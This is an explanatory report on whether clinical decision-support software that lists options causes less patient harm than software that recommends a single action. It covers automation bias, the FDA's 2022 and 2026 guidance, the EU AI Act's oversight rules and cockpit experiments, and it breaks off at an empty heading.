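# Clinical AI that offers options and clinical AI that recommends: does the difference reduce harm?

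## What it means to offer options and what it means to recommend

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information, warnings or advice about a patient, while the clinician makes the decision. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces its first use to the 1980s and notes that clinicians now commonly use it through the electronic medical record. Some products only describe the patient, some list several possible treatments, and some name a single treatment. Lawmakers and designers have often assumed that software is safer when it doesn't name a single treatment, because a trained person then has to choose. Whether patients come to less harm that way is an empirical question.

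Hospital doctors encounter decision support most often when prescribing. *On the alert* (2013) describes the usual arrangement, in which the doctor enters the order on a computer and software uses a database of medical knowledge to produce an alert if, say, two drugs interact. Risk scores turn test results and vital signs into a number, such as the chance that a patient will deteriorate overnight. An order set bundles the usual orders for one situation, such as admission to critical care, an example from the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Diagnostic programs take in symptoms and results, and some return a ranked list of possible diseases, according to *Toward Safer Diagnoses* (2026).

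Language models are harder to classify because the form of their advice depends on the question as much as on the product. A doctor who asks a model "what could this be?" will probably get a list, while a doctor who asks "what should I give?" may get a single drug.

### One patient, six outputs

In a hypothetical case, a hospital admits a 68-year-old woman with pneumonia who is well enough for an ordinary ward. Her record lists a penicillin allergy from childhood but doesn't describe the reaction. Penicillins are a standard treatment for pneumonia, and many people with such an entry turn out to have no allergy when tested. Ceftriaxone, a distant relative of penicillin, is safe for most people whose past reaction was mild. Levofloxacin is unrelated to penicillin but has side effects, including on tendons and heart rhythm. A careful doctor would ask the patient what she remembers about the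 reaction.

The same software, working from the same data, could present its output in any of six forms.

| Form | What the doctor sees | If the doctor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "X-ray report: pneumonia. Oxygen slightly low. Penicillin allergy in childhood, reaction unknown." | No antibiotic |
| Risk flag | "Raised risk of death within 30 days." | No antibiotic |
| Option list | "Ceftriaxone with azithromycin; ceftriaxone with doxycycline; levofloxacin" (alphabetical) | No antibiotic |
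| Ranked list | "1. Levofloxacin. 2. Ceftriaxone with azithromycin. 3. Ceftriaxone with doxycycline." | No antibiotic |
| Single recommendation | "Start levofloxacin." | No antibiotic |
| Action taken unless stopped | "Ordering levofloxacin in 10 minutes. Cancel?" | The pharmacy receives the order |

The summary and the risk flag are *descriptive outputs*, which describe the patient without naming an action. An *option list* gives two or more possible diagnoses or actions, ranked or unranked, for the clinician to choose from. A *recommendation* puts one diagnosis or action forward as the preferred one. The ranked list is an option list, but its top item is also a preferred one. A doctor who weighs all three lines has used it as a list, but one who takes the first line in a hurry has in effect received a recommendation.

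Even the plainer forms shape the decision. Someone had to choose what went into the summary, and if it had left out "reaction unknown" the doctor might never have thought to ask. An option list can also lack the right option. *Automation*, a chapter of a 2003 design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns of trouble when the automated options do not fit the situation and the user cannot go outside them.

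All six outputs reach the doctor before she has chosen a treatment. A *critique* is advice about a decision the clinician has already entered. If the doctor orders amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and a message then warns her of the patient's allergy, that message is a critique. Most drug alerts are critiques, although people rarely call them that. *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2021) lists critiquing as a separate kind of support, alongside alerting, interpreting, assisting, diagnosing and managing.

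### Stages and levels of automation

Engineers had sorted automated systems along similar lines well before hospitals faced the problem. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published the best-known scheme in 2000. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, summarise it as two separate measures. The first is which stage of human thinking the machine supports (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, or carrying the decision out), and the second is how much of the work at that stage the machine does.

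For the woman with pneumonia, collecting her X-ray report and allergy history into a summary is information acquisition. Computing her risk of death is analysis. Listing, ranking and recommending antibiotics are all decision selection, and sending the order to the pharmacy is action. The scheme fits medicine fairly well. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (2026), a review of AI that checks patients' medication lists, assigns gathering the list to the first stage, spotting discrepancies to the second and resolving them to the third.

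For the later stages there is a finer scale with ten levels, which the FAA reproduces in its standard. From the bottom up, the system:

1. offers no assistance;
2. offers a complete set of action alternatives;
3. narrows the selection to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out an action once the user approves;
6. allows the user a limited time to veto before it acts;
7. acts, then informs the user;
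8. acts, and informs the user only on request;
9. acts, and informs the user only if the system's own criteria call for it;
10. acts with no human involvement.

The option list for the pneumonia patient is at level 3, the single recommendation at level 4, and the order with a ten-minute countdown at level 6. The ranked list has no level of its own and falls somewhere between 3 and 4. The summary and the risk flag would count as level 1 because they give no help in choosing an action. The stages are needed as well as the levels because the software has still done a lot of work at the earlier stages in those two cases.

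Manzey and colleagues also combine the two measurements under one term, the *degree of automation*, which Wickens and others introduced in 2010. The degree rises when a machine does more within a stage or takes on a later stage. On this measure, moving from an option list to a recommendation is a small step, because the stage stays the same and the level rises by one. Moving from a recommendation to an order that goes through by itself is a larger step, and the FAA standard sets its boundary there. It advises that, for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred alternative. Favoring option lists over recommendations on safety grounds is therefore more cautious than the FAA's guidance.

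### Three meanings of "framing"

When people say that a product "only offers options", they may mean its label, its display, or who has to act before anything happens. A product can fit the description in one of these senses but not in another.

The label is what the maker, a regulator or a payer calls the product, together with the maker's stated use. Labels for the same software can conflict. The American Medical Association maintains the billing codes that US doctors use, and its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, classifies medical AI as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. The first level of "autonomous" includes software that recommends a specific treatment and leaves a doctor to implement or reject it. "Start levofloxacin" would seem to fit that description. Yet the FDA, whose legal test otherwise favours lists over a single directive, discusses software that recommends a specific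 antibiotic as decision support, and does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate. The same software could therefore be autonomous for billing and decision support for regulation. A stricter and more useful definition of an *autonomous system* is software whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the individual case, which excludes software whose recommendations need a clinician's signature.

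The display is what the clinician sees, including the number of options, their order and wording, and the reasons given for them. "Consider levofloxacin" and "start levofloxacin" name the same drug, but the second is more forceful. An order set with some boxes ticked in advance recommends those items, even if it is laid out and labelled as a list of choices. Option lists also vary in how much they tell the clinician. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Tim Miller under which software would give evidence for and against several possibilities and recommend none of them. Miller's example is a skin cancer tool that filters out unlikely conditions, presents a few plausible ones such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and gives the evidence for and against each. For the pneumonia patient, the entry for ceftriaxone would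 show that it is a usual treatment and that it carries a small chance of a reaction. This gives the clinician much more information than three drug names in alphabetical order but, as Sporsem and colleagues acknowledge, takes more effort to use.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the clinician does nothing, which is the easiest way to see who must act. In five of the six forms, the patient gets no antibiotic until the doctor orders one, but with the countdown she gets levofloxacin unless somebody objects. The AMA taxonomy also makes this distinction, but only within its autonomous category. At level II, the doctor has a reasonable opportunity to stop an impending action, and at level III, the software starts treatment that continues unless a doctor intervenes.

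A system that displays no recommendation can still have the power to act. A *hard stop* is an alert that blocks an order and that the clinician cannot simply dismiss. For example, an order for amoxicillin might not go through until a pharmacist has removed the allergy entry. The text on the screen may be purely descriptive ("penicillin allergy on record"), but the alert affects what the patient receives far more than a single recommendation in the corner of the screen that the doctor is free to ignore. A study that compares "options" with "recommendations" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which of the three meanings it changed.

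### How advice goes wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. For example, a doctor who would normally ask about the childhood reaction might skip the question because levofloxacin is already on the screen. The FDA distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. A *commission error* is following wrong advice, as when the software recommends amoxicillin because the allergy appears only in a scanned letter it did not process, and the doctor signs the prescription. An *omission error* is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when the doctor chooses amoxicillin herself and assumes there is no allergy because no alert appears.

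Experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest that commission errors can happen in three ways. A person may not fully check the advice against other information, may see contradictory information and side with the machine anyway, or may look at the contradictory information without taking it in. The difference may matter for design. A list with evidence for and against each item might help someone who would not otherwise have looked. It is less clear whether it would help someone who looks at the evidence without taking it in, or who takes it in but trusts the machine more.

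*Over-reliance* means accepting advice that should be rejected, as when the doctor signs for the amoxicillin. *Under-reliance* means rejecting advice that should be accepted, as when she dismisses a correct allergy warning because the last one was nonsense. Sporsem and colleagues trace over-reliance to unwarranted trust and under-reliance to unwarranted distrust. Public discussion of medical AI tends to focus on over-reliance, perhaps because a doctor following bad advice makes a more striking story than one ignoring good advice.

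*The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care* (2011) separates active alerts, which require the user to act on them, from passive ones, which do not. An *interruptive alert* is an active alert that stops work until the clinician responds, such as a box that covers the prescribing screen until the doctor selects a reason. An *override* is the clinician's decision to dismiss an alert and continue. If a doctor dismisses a penicillin allergy warning because the patient took amoxicillin last year without trouble, that override may well be good medicine. *Beyond the threshold* (2013) reports that overrides are common. A count of overrides does not by itself show how many were mistakes. *Alert fatigue* is declining attention to warnings after many that were irrelevant or wrong. A doctor who has closed twenty trivial alerts in a morning may close the next one unread, even if it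 concerns a patient who nearly died from penicillin.

### Counting both kinds of harm

Anything that makes a doctor less likely to adopt a wrong answer from the AI may also make her less likely to adopt a right one. Option lists and recommendations therefore have to be compared by total harm, not just by how often doctors follow bad advice.

Some simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the software's preferred answer is right. Let *w* be the share of its wrong answers that doctors adopt, and *r* the share of its right answers that they adopt. For an option list, "adopting" means choosing the item that the software would have recommended. Suppose that a doctor who passes over a right answer chooses a wrong one, and that a doctor who passes over a wrong answer chooses a right one. The share of patients who get the wrong treatment is then

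(1 − *p*) × *w* + *p* × (1 − *r*).

The first term counts bad advice followed and the second counts good advice ignored.

In an invented example, doctors given a single recommendation adopt 60% of the wrong answers and 95% of the right ones, while doctors given an option list adopt 30% and 85%. If the software is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, the recommendation leads to 105 errors, 60 from following bad advice and 45 from ignoring good advice. The list leads to 165, with 30 from following bad advice and 135 from ignoring good advice. The list halves the errors that people worry about most, those from following bad advice, but more patients get the wrong treatment overall. If the software is right in only 600 cases out of 1,000, the recommendation leads to 270 errors and the list to 210. At these adoption rates, the two forms lead to the same number of errors when the software is right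 75% of the time.

The numbers show how a study can mislead, though they prove nothing about real doctors. An experiment that gave doctors only wrong advice would favour the list at every level of accuracy, and one that gave them only correct advice would favour the recommendation.

The formula also simplifies real cases. A doctor who ignores good advice often chooses well on her own, so a fair trial also needs a group of doctors working without the software. Some errors do more harm than others. A severe allergic reaction can kill within minutes, while a second-best antibiotic may do no lasting damage. The formula also leaves out omission errors, since it covers only the cases in which the software gives an answer. Alert fatigue is even harder to count, because useless warnings may lead a doctor to stop reading them, and the patient harmed may be a different one, weeks later.

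## US device rules: a list of options or a single answer

The belief that lists are safer than single answers has had its largest practical effect in US medical device law. If a program counts as a medical device, its maker has to meet the FDA's device requirements, which for many products include clearance or approval before sale. Otherwise, the maker can sell it to hospitals without FDA review. Since 2022, whether a program counts as a device has depended partly on whether it shows the doctor several options or one.

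The line comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016 and added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the main US statute on drugs and devices. Under that section, decision support is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system such as an ECG.
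2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

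The FDA calls software that meets all four criteria *Non-Device CDS*. The criteria on images and medical information concern the software's inputs. A program that analyses the pneumonia patient's X-ray is a device whatever it displays, while one that uses the radiologist's written report may not be. Similarly, a single glucose result from the laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The argument about lists and single answers concerns the other two criteria, the *recommendation criterion* (number 3) and the *independent-review criterion* (number 4).

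The FDA introduced the preference for lists. Congress used the word "recommendations" without specifying how many options the software must show, and "start levofloxacin" is a recommendation in the ordinary sense.

### The 2022 guidance

The FDA had relied on the clinician's judgement as a safeguard long before the Cures Act. Sidley's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2022), a law firm's critique, describes a 1987 draft policy that would have spared software from active regulation if it involved "competent human intervention" before any effect on health. The agency eventually dropped that approach after companies complained that clinicians could not be expected to fully understand increasingly complex programs. In a 2019 draft, it proposed sorting software by risk. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, the draft considered how much the software's information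 mattered to the decision and how ill the patient was. The FDA planned not to enforce its device rules against software that only informed the care of non-serious conditions.

The final guidance of September 2022 left out that plan and focused on the form of the output. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* explains that the FDA split the recommendation criterion into four conditions. The software had to give recommendations that inform a decision. It could not give a "specific" preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive, support time-critical decisions, or replace or direct the clinician's judgement.

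The FDA treated single outputs differently from lists of options because of automation bias. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* quotes the agency as saying that this bias "may be more likely to occur" with a single, specific output than with a list of options. Although that claim was tentative, the FDA based a firm rule on it. Software with a single specific output failed the recommendation criterion and was therefore a device, regardless of its accuracy. Sidley reports from an FDA webinar that even advice to do nothing counted as a specific output.

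For the pneumonia patient, both the alphabetical list and the ranked list with levofloxacin at the top could pass, while "start levofloxacin" failed. A risk flag could also fail, even though it specifies no action, because the FDA counted a risk score for a particular condition as a specific output. The FDA had drawn its line just below the single suggestion on the ten-level scale of automation. The National Law Review pointed out that the FDA had not defined "time-critical", so even software that offered a list of options might fail if it did so within a short window.

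### The January 2026 revision

The FDA replaced this guidance on January 6, 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental. That fairly describes the legal text, but the practical effect may be larger.

Software that gives a single specific output still fails the recommendation criterion, so it remains a device in law. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to exercise *enforcement discretion*, meaning that it does not intend to enforce rules that still apply. The maker can sell the software without FDA review for as long as the agency keeps to that intention, but guidance does not bind the agency.

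The FDA also removed the sentence comparing a single output with a list. It now discusses automation bias under the independent-review criterion, which concerns whether the clinician has the time and information to check the advice. In their slides from a March FDA webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm that time-critical use no longer counts against software under the recommendation criterion but still counts against it under independent review. The January 6 text still had some leftover references to time-critical decisions under the recommendation criterion, and the FDA issued a corrected version on January 29, which is now in force.

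The FDA kept its rule against single answers, but narrowed the rule's consequences and dropped its earlier explanation for it. The FDA now relies on its reading of the statute, under which a single answer does not count as "supporting or providing recommendations", and makes no claim about how doctors behave.

### Paired examples

The new guidance gives seven examples of single-output software that the FDA does not intend to regulate, each with at least one similar example that it will still regulate. Five of the seven illustrate this pattern.

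| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA still regulates | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts risk of an event in the next 24 hours | Time |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Inputs |
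| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one care pathway | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | Time |
| Estimates risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Time |
| Drafts a report, with a specific diagnosis, from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image | Inputs |

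Both versions in each of these pairs give one answer. They differ in how urgent the decision is or in what data the software takes in.

The two cardiovascular examples show why time matters under the FDA's rule. If a program predicts a raised risk over the coming years, the doctor can repeat the blood test, look up how the score works and discuss treatment at the next visit. If it predicts a heart attack within 24 hours, she has to act on the number more or less as it stands, so the FDA considers that she cannot independently review its basis. Urgent warnings are also the most dangerous to ignore when they are right. The rule allows them, but their makers must satisfy the agency before doctors rely on them.

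In the earlier formula for total errors, a review before sale mainly affects *p*, the software's accuracy, while the display affects *w* and *r*, the rates at which doctors adopt wrong and right answers. Under US law, the display has also helped determine whether anyone reviews *p*. A maker that turns a single answer into a ranked list changes what doctors do with the output, by an uncertain amount, and may also avoid an outside check on the software's accuracy. Patients could therefore be worse off even if lists do reduce over-reliance.

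The FDA's antibiotic example seems to conflict with its condition that "only one option is clinically appropriate." Doctors often have several reasonable antibiotics to choose from, and the hypothetical list for the woman with pneumonia had three regimens. If the condition means what it appears to mean, "start levofloxacin" falls outside the FDA's leniency in her case. Yet the FDA names antibiotic selection as a typical case for leniency, based on three kinds of information that do not include allergies. Perhaps the agency means the option that the software identifies as best for the patient, which is a much looser test.

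The other examples do not resolve this. One describes software that normally gives several possible diagnoses and may give only one "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable", a strict standard. In the back pain example, there are two pathways, conservative management and referral to a surgical specialist, and the software only has to choose one of them for each patient. The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate", and in practice the maker has to decide first whether its product qualifies.

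### When a list is a device and a single message is not

Other examples in the guidance show that a program that gives a list can be classified either way. One program gives a doctor a prioritised list of chemotherapy drugs, and another gives a prioritised list of depression treatments, both based on outcomes in a database of studies. The FDA treats the chemotherapy program as Non-Device CDS and the depression program as a device.

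The reason is what the doctor can find out. The chemotherapy program identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, and points out the ones that most closely match the patient. The depression program provides neither the full reports nor the closest matches, and it leaves out the warnings from the drugs' labels, so its user sees a list but has little to judge it by. Requiring this kind of information is close to Miller's proposal that software should supply evidence for and against each possibility. It seems a more direct answer to over-reliance than counting the items on the screen, though doctors may not read the evidence.

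Single messages can be exempt. The FDA's list of Non-Device CDS includes warnings about drug interactions and allergies, provided the clinician can review their basis. It also includes an alert that tells a doctor she has ordered a duplicate test and gives one specific piece of advice, to cancel it. These are critiques, and they make up much of the decision support that hospital doctors see daily.

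By contrast, software that analyses a patient's record to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then alerts a clinician is a device. The alert may show only "possible sepsis", a description that leaves every treatment decision to the doctor, but the FDA treats it as a specific diagnostic output on a time-critical matter. It therefore fails both the recommendation and the independent-review criteria. Under these rules, software that only lists options is sometimes exempt from device regulation, but merely informing the clinician does not qualify software for an exemption.

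### The paper behind the automation-bias passage

The only footnote in the FDA's passage on automation bias cites *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, a six-page paper by M. L. Cummings from a 2004 conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The paper discusses earlier research and design problems, mainly in aviation and military command and control. It is neither a trial nor a systematic review, and it does not test clinicians.

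Cummings argued that people who receive a computer-generated solution tend to accept it as correct, and then disregard contradictory information or never look for it. Time pressure can make this worse. Cummings advised against high levels of automation where time is short and conditions keep changing, because a decision aid cannot be perfectly reliable in those settings. Cummings favoured leaving monotonous work to the machine and keeping the operator actively involved in decisions.

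This evidence reasonably supports, by analogy, the FDA's concern about urgent decisions, because an intensive care doctor, like an air traffic controller, may have to act before there is time to check the software's advice. It is much weaker evidence for the claim in the 2022 guidance that a doctor with an afternoon to decide chooses better when offered three antibiotics rather than one.

By 2026, researchers had run many experiments that gave clinicians automated advice, some of which varied the form of the advice. The FDA cited none of them at this point in its guidance, though its staff may know far more research than they cite, since a guidance document is not a literature review. The FDA's preference for lists may be correct, but the guidance is poor evidence for that preference.

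### Objections to the rules

Sidley objected in 2022 that when software finds one outcome far more probable than the rest, adding unlikely alternatives could do more harm than good. The adoption rates in the earlier invented example show how this might happen. If the software is right 95% of the time, doctors who get a single recommendation make about 78 errors in 1,000 cases, and doctors who get a list make about 158. The list prevents 15 errors from following wrong advice but adds 95 in which doctors reject a right answer for an alternative included mainly to fill the list. Unlikely options can also prompt unnecessary tests, which the formula does not count.

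The 2026 revision largely answers this objection by relaxing the rule for cases where one answer stands out. But this relies on someone being able to tell which cases those are. A program that wrongly rates every alternative as improbable will give a single answer with complete confidence, and the doctor may have no hint that she should consider anything else.

Sidley also argued that Congress cannot have meant automation bias to disqualify software, because all decision support involves automation. This argument is persuasive against the 2022 reading of the recommendation criterion, but weaker against the current guidance. Congress wrote in the independent-review criterion that clinicians should not be meant to rely primarily on the software, and automation bias is an obvious way they might come to do so.

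The FDA's guidance does not clearly define urgency. Its examples treat a 24-hour prediction as time-critical and a 90-day prediction as not, but they give no rule for periods in between, such as a week. The guidance also classifies software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as a time-critical device, although that example gives no time horizon. Sidley added that some emergencies may call for more AI, since speed is one of its strengths.

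One can also argue that the rules are now too loose. A long-term cardiovascular risk score can reach doctors without an outside body checking its accuracy. If it underestimates risk for one group of patients, many of them may go untreated. No single doctor is likely to notice, because each sees only a few such patients and the heart attacks come years later. Showing the score next to other information does little to prevent this harm, because the score itself is wrong.

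The FDA relies mainly on disclosure. It recommends that makers describe the data behind their software and the results of their validation studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the tool suits their patients. This helps a careful reader, but it leaves busy doctors to do a job that agency staff would do for a regulated device. The statute also lets the health secretary bring software back under device rules, by a formal order after public comment, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

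Software that hospitals build for themselves raises similar worries. *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

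### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

European law addresses over-reliance on AI with rules that don't depend on how many options a system offers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment under the EU's device rules. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, particularly where a system provides "information or recommendations" for human decisions.

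That phrase covers a risk flag as well as a single drug, so a European maker gains nothing under Article 14 by switching to a list. The duty is broader than the American test but less strict. Awareness is a modest safeguard, because Manzey and colleagues found that some people look at contradictory information without taking it in.

This duty does not yet bind the makers of medical devices that contain AI. As enacted, the Act would apply it to AI in those devices from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2, 2028 at the latest.

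### Language models and the FDA's next steps

The FDA has not revised its decision support guidance since January 2026, but it has begun to consider software for which counting options makes little sense. In a discussion paper dated August 18, 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency asks for views on devices built with generative AI but proposes no policy change.

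*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sketches a grid for judging risk. One axis is the severity of harm if someone relies on a wrong output. The other is what the software does, with four levels: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking with a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. The order for levofloxacin with a ten-minute countdown would probably belong at the supervised level, while "start levofloxacin" would be action-directing.

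The FDA also suggests that directiveness may be a matter of degree. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it grows more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". A disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can also become more directive as it goes on, even though the product and its label stay the same. A doctor might begin by asking a language model for the possible causes of a fever and, five questions later, have a drug and a dose.

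This approach does not map precisely onto the January decision support guidance, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes. The article gives a cardiovascular risk score as an example of a non-directive output, at the low end of the new scale. Under the January guidance, much the same score is a specific output that fails the recommendation criterion and escapes regulation only through enforcement discretion. The discussion paper also does not settle which generative AI functions are devices, a gap that Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) considers critical for many developers.

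The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS published *GenAI*, a report on the responses. One was *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, including device makers with an obvious interest in lighter rules. The Chamber complained that the line between "non-directive" and "action-directing" is not self-evident, and warned that sharp boundaries could lead manufacturers to design around the categories instead of the actual risk. The 2022 guidance had already created that incentive, because displaying a second item on the screen could help a product avoid regulation. The Chamber also asked the FDA to count both the harm from sending patients to care they don't need and the harm from failing to send those who do need it.

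In October 2026 the FDA listed draft guidance on generative AI among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Covington had cautioned in August that formal policy might still be months or years away.

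## Theory and cockpit experiments: when a recommendation should help or harm

Since at least 1990, aviation researchers have compared *status displays*, which show the pilot what is wrong with the aircraft, with *command displays*, which show the pilot what to do about it. A status display corresponds to a descriptive output from clinical AI, and a command display corresponds to a recommendation.

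Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were designing cockpit displays to warn of ice on an aircraft, explain that a command is attractive because it saves the crew from having to work out what to do once they have a diagnosis, when they have little time and few clear signs to go on. Pilots could use this help, because 93% of the 386 airline pilots who answered the project's survey relied mainly on looking for ice, and they cannot see every surface of the aircraft from the cockpit.

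A command saves the doctor a step, but that step is also a chance to notice a mistake. A doctor who has to choose an antibiotic may think to ask about the allergy, while one who sees "start levofloxacin" may not. A command should therefore help more than a status display when it is right and harm more when it is wrong. This is only a tendency, since a doctor can check a recommendation and can also take a summary on trust. A status display leaves her only the last inference, so if the X-ray report in the summary belongs to another patient, she can reason correctly from it and still give the wrong treatment.

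### The icing experiment

Sarter and Schroeder tested this prediction in 2001 with 27 pilots in three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display and one had a command display. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches on which the aircraft encountered ice. The status display showed whether the ice was on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back. The command display also recommended a response. Confusing the two kinds is dangerous because the recoveries are nearly opposite. Pilots push the nose down when an iced wing stalls but pull back when an iced tailplane does.

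The researchers varied the aid's accuracy from one approach to the next. Both displays helped when the aid was accurate. When it was inaccurate, both groups did worse than the pilots who had no aid, and the loss was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Manzey and colleagues attribute this mainly to pilots following the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

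Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields, including medicine, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Their results support the view that a wrong command does more harm than a wrong status display, although nine pilots is a small group. The conclusion goes further than the results because it leaves out how often a real aid would be wrong. A command display that does more harm on one flight in a thousand could still be the better choice if it does more good on the other 999. The status display also did harm when it was wrong, since pilots given a wrong diagnosis did worse than pilots given none.

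Two other experiments had similar results. In a 1990 study, Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. An imperfect aid hurt their performance more when it recommended an action than when it only identified the aircraft. In a 2007 study described by Manzey and colleagues, Rovira and others compared one aid that gave information with three that gave increasing help in choosing a military command decision. All four aids improved decisions when they were accurate. Wrong advice harmed decisions most when the aid named a single best decision.

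### A display of possible routes

None of the status displays in these experiments was an option list. The closest cockpit equivalent comes from Delft University of Technology, where Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, had eight helicopter pilots fly around bad weather in a simulator. Each pilot used three displays:

- a plain map of the helicopter, the target and the weather;
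- an advisory display, which added one suggested route;
- a constraint-based display, which shaded all the points where the pilot could safely turn and showed how much distance each would add.

The software behind the second and third displays could only plan routes with a single turn. The researchers created two situations that it handled badly. In one, the shortest route ran through a gap between two storms and needed two turns. In the other, a new storm appeared on the map but the software did not account for it.

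| Situation | Plain map | Advisory display | Constraint-based display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between storms | 8 of 8 pilots chose the best route | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New storm | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The difference in the first row is statistically significant, but the one in the second is not. The pilots could see that the suggested route ran straight through the new storm, and they did not simply follow it. Half of them still set off in the suggested direction and added a detour. Friesen and colleagues suspect that the suggestion had primed the pilots, so they took the first workable route instead of looking for the best one.

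The advisory display did have benefits. On the course without a surprise storm, pilots predicted twice whether their fuel would last to the end. Their predictions were never too optimistic with the advisory display, but were too optimistic four times with the plain map and five times with the constraint-based display. The constraint-based display avoided most of the harm from bad advice, but overall it led to 14 good decisions out of 16, the same as the plain map. Some pilots complained that it was hard to learn and left them too much to work out for themselves.

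The pilots preferred the advisory display, even on the course where its advice was visibly wrong. Most did not realise that their decisions had got worse. If a hospital chose between an option list and a recommendation by asking its doctors which they liked, it could easily pick the more harmful one.

### Pooling the experiments

Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments, most of them with students, in a 2014 meta-analysis. They asked whether a higher degree of automation improves performance when the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails, a trade-off they call the *lumberjack effect* because taller trees fall harder. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched on a scale from −1 to +1. A higher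 degree of automation went with better routine performance (+0.51) and worse performance after a failure (−0.34).

The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing an action. The figures were +0.68 and −0.90, and the researchers concluded that the step from analysis to choice is a critical boundary. On a quick reading, this seems to be strong evidence against recommendations.

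This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. In one of them, the problem appeared only with an aid that carried out the actions itself. A breakdown also meant that the automation stopped working and people had to do the task by hand, which is a different problem from following wrong advice. The −0.90 does not include Sarter and Schroeder's result with inaccurate advice. An option list and a recommendation are also on the same side of the proposed boundary, because both help to choose an action, so the meta-analysis is more relevant to replacing either of them with a summary.

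The Berlin experiment also tested wrong advice directly, and its result conflicts with the icing study. Manzey and colleagues asked 56 engineering students to manage faults in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some had no aid, and others had one that only diagnosed the fault, one that also recommended repairs, or one that carried out the repairs once the student approved. Automation bias appeared with all three aids, and its strength did not depend on the type of aid. Perhaps the diagnosis was the hard part of this task, and students who accepted it had little left to decide. If so, replacing recommendations with descriptions will not help much in areas of medicine where the treatment follows almost automatically from the diagnosis.

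Lorenz and others found some evidence in the other direction in an earlier study of a similar task. People checked the diagnosis for longer when the aid would act unless they vetoed it, perhaps because the threat of automatic action kept them alert. Manzey and colleagues caution that the conditions also differed in time pressure and that practice had strong effects.

### A model of joint accuracy

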